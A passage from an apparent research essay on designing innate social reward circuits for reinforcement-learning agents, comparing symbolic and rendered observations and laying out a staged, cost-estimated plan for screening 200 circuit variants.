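A privileged critic is the best of the three because the policy still has to act on what it sees and can learn that looking is useful. But the critic makes learning easier, so the number of encounters the agent needs would be weak evidence of how many an animal or a child needs. The critic also doesn't fix a reward that is computed from the simulator's record of the smile.

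If the circuit itself works from pixels, its reward will sometimes be wrong. The critic has to predict the reward the agent actually gets, including any errors, so the designer should give it the circuit's outputs as well as the state of the room. A frozen vision network like the one Marangola and colleagues used would reduce computation and keep the policy's training from changing the concepts the circuit reads. If the agent plans with its critic, the critic would have to learn without labels.

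### Screening many circuits with symbols

A researcher can combine the speed of symbols with a more realistic final test. Suppose there are 200 versions of an instinct circuit to compare, with five training runs each. As a rough guide, take one GPU-hour for a symbolic run, as in Multi-Agent Craftax, and 150 for a rendered one, as in Marangola and colleagues' comparison. Rendering everything would take 150,000 GPU-hours. A staged design could go like this:

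1. **Test all 200 circuits with symbols (1,000 GPU-hours).** The mood label goes only into the agent's observations, with separate codes for its own feelings and the caregiver's. The label disappears when her face is out of view, is sometimes wrong, and sometimes responds to a doll.
2. **Repeat the test for the best 20 with new random seeds, and keep ten (100 GPU-hours).** If a useless circuit has a 5% chance of passing the first test by luck, 200 useless circuits would produce about ten passes.
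3. **Test those ten with rendered faces and voices, together with ten of the rejected circuits chosen at random (15,000 GPU-hours).** Portraits, forced smiles and new people belong in this stage.

This takes 16,100 GPU-hours, about a ninth of the cost of rendering everything.

The last stage includes the rejected circuits because the first stage can wrongly pass or wrongly reject a circuit. A circuit may pass with symbols only because its inputs are tidy. It might work when "happy" is a separate number but fail on images, where a smile is mixed up with the caregiver's identity, the lighting and the angle of her head. It might also handle the doll that the designer thought of but be fooled by a reflection in a window. A circuit that rewards the agent for the caregiver's presence might look harmless with symbols but lead an agent with a camera to hold its face so close to hers that it can't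 see anything else.

With symbols, researchers may also wrongly reject a circuit whose benefits come from perception. An innate tendency to turn towards faces, for example, looks useless if the agent receives the mood label no matter where it looks. Another circuit might depend on the agent's own laugh sounding like the caregiver's, a similarity that separate codes for the two laughs would remove. Curiosity could also fail if the few numbers that represent the caregiver are so predictable that the agent soon loses interest in her.

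Retesting ten rejected circuits gives only a rough check. If none of them worked with rendered faces, the researcher could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of the 190 rejected circuits, or almost 50, would have worked. Retesting 30 with the same result would lower that limit to about 10% but take another 15,000 GPU-hours.

When a circuit passes a test with symbols but fails it with rendered faces, the researcher can put the labels back one at a time to find out why. If replacing the face detector with an exact label makes the agent helpful again, the detector was probably the problem. If it doesn't, the researcher can replace the circuit's estimate of the other agent's mood with the true value. If the agent then helps, the circuit's estimate was wrong. If it still doesn't help, the problem is probably in the reward or in the policy's ability to act on its inputs.
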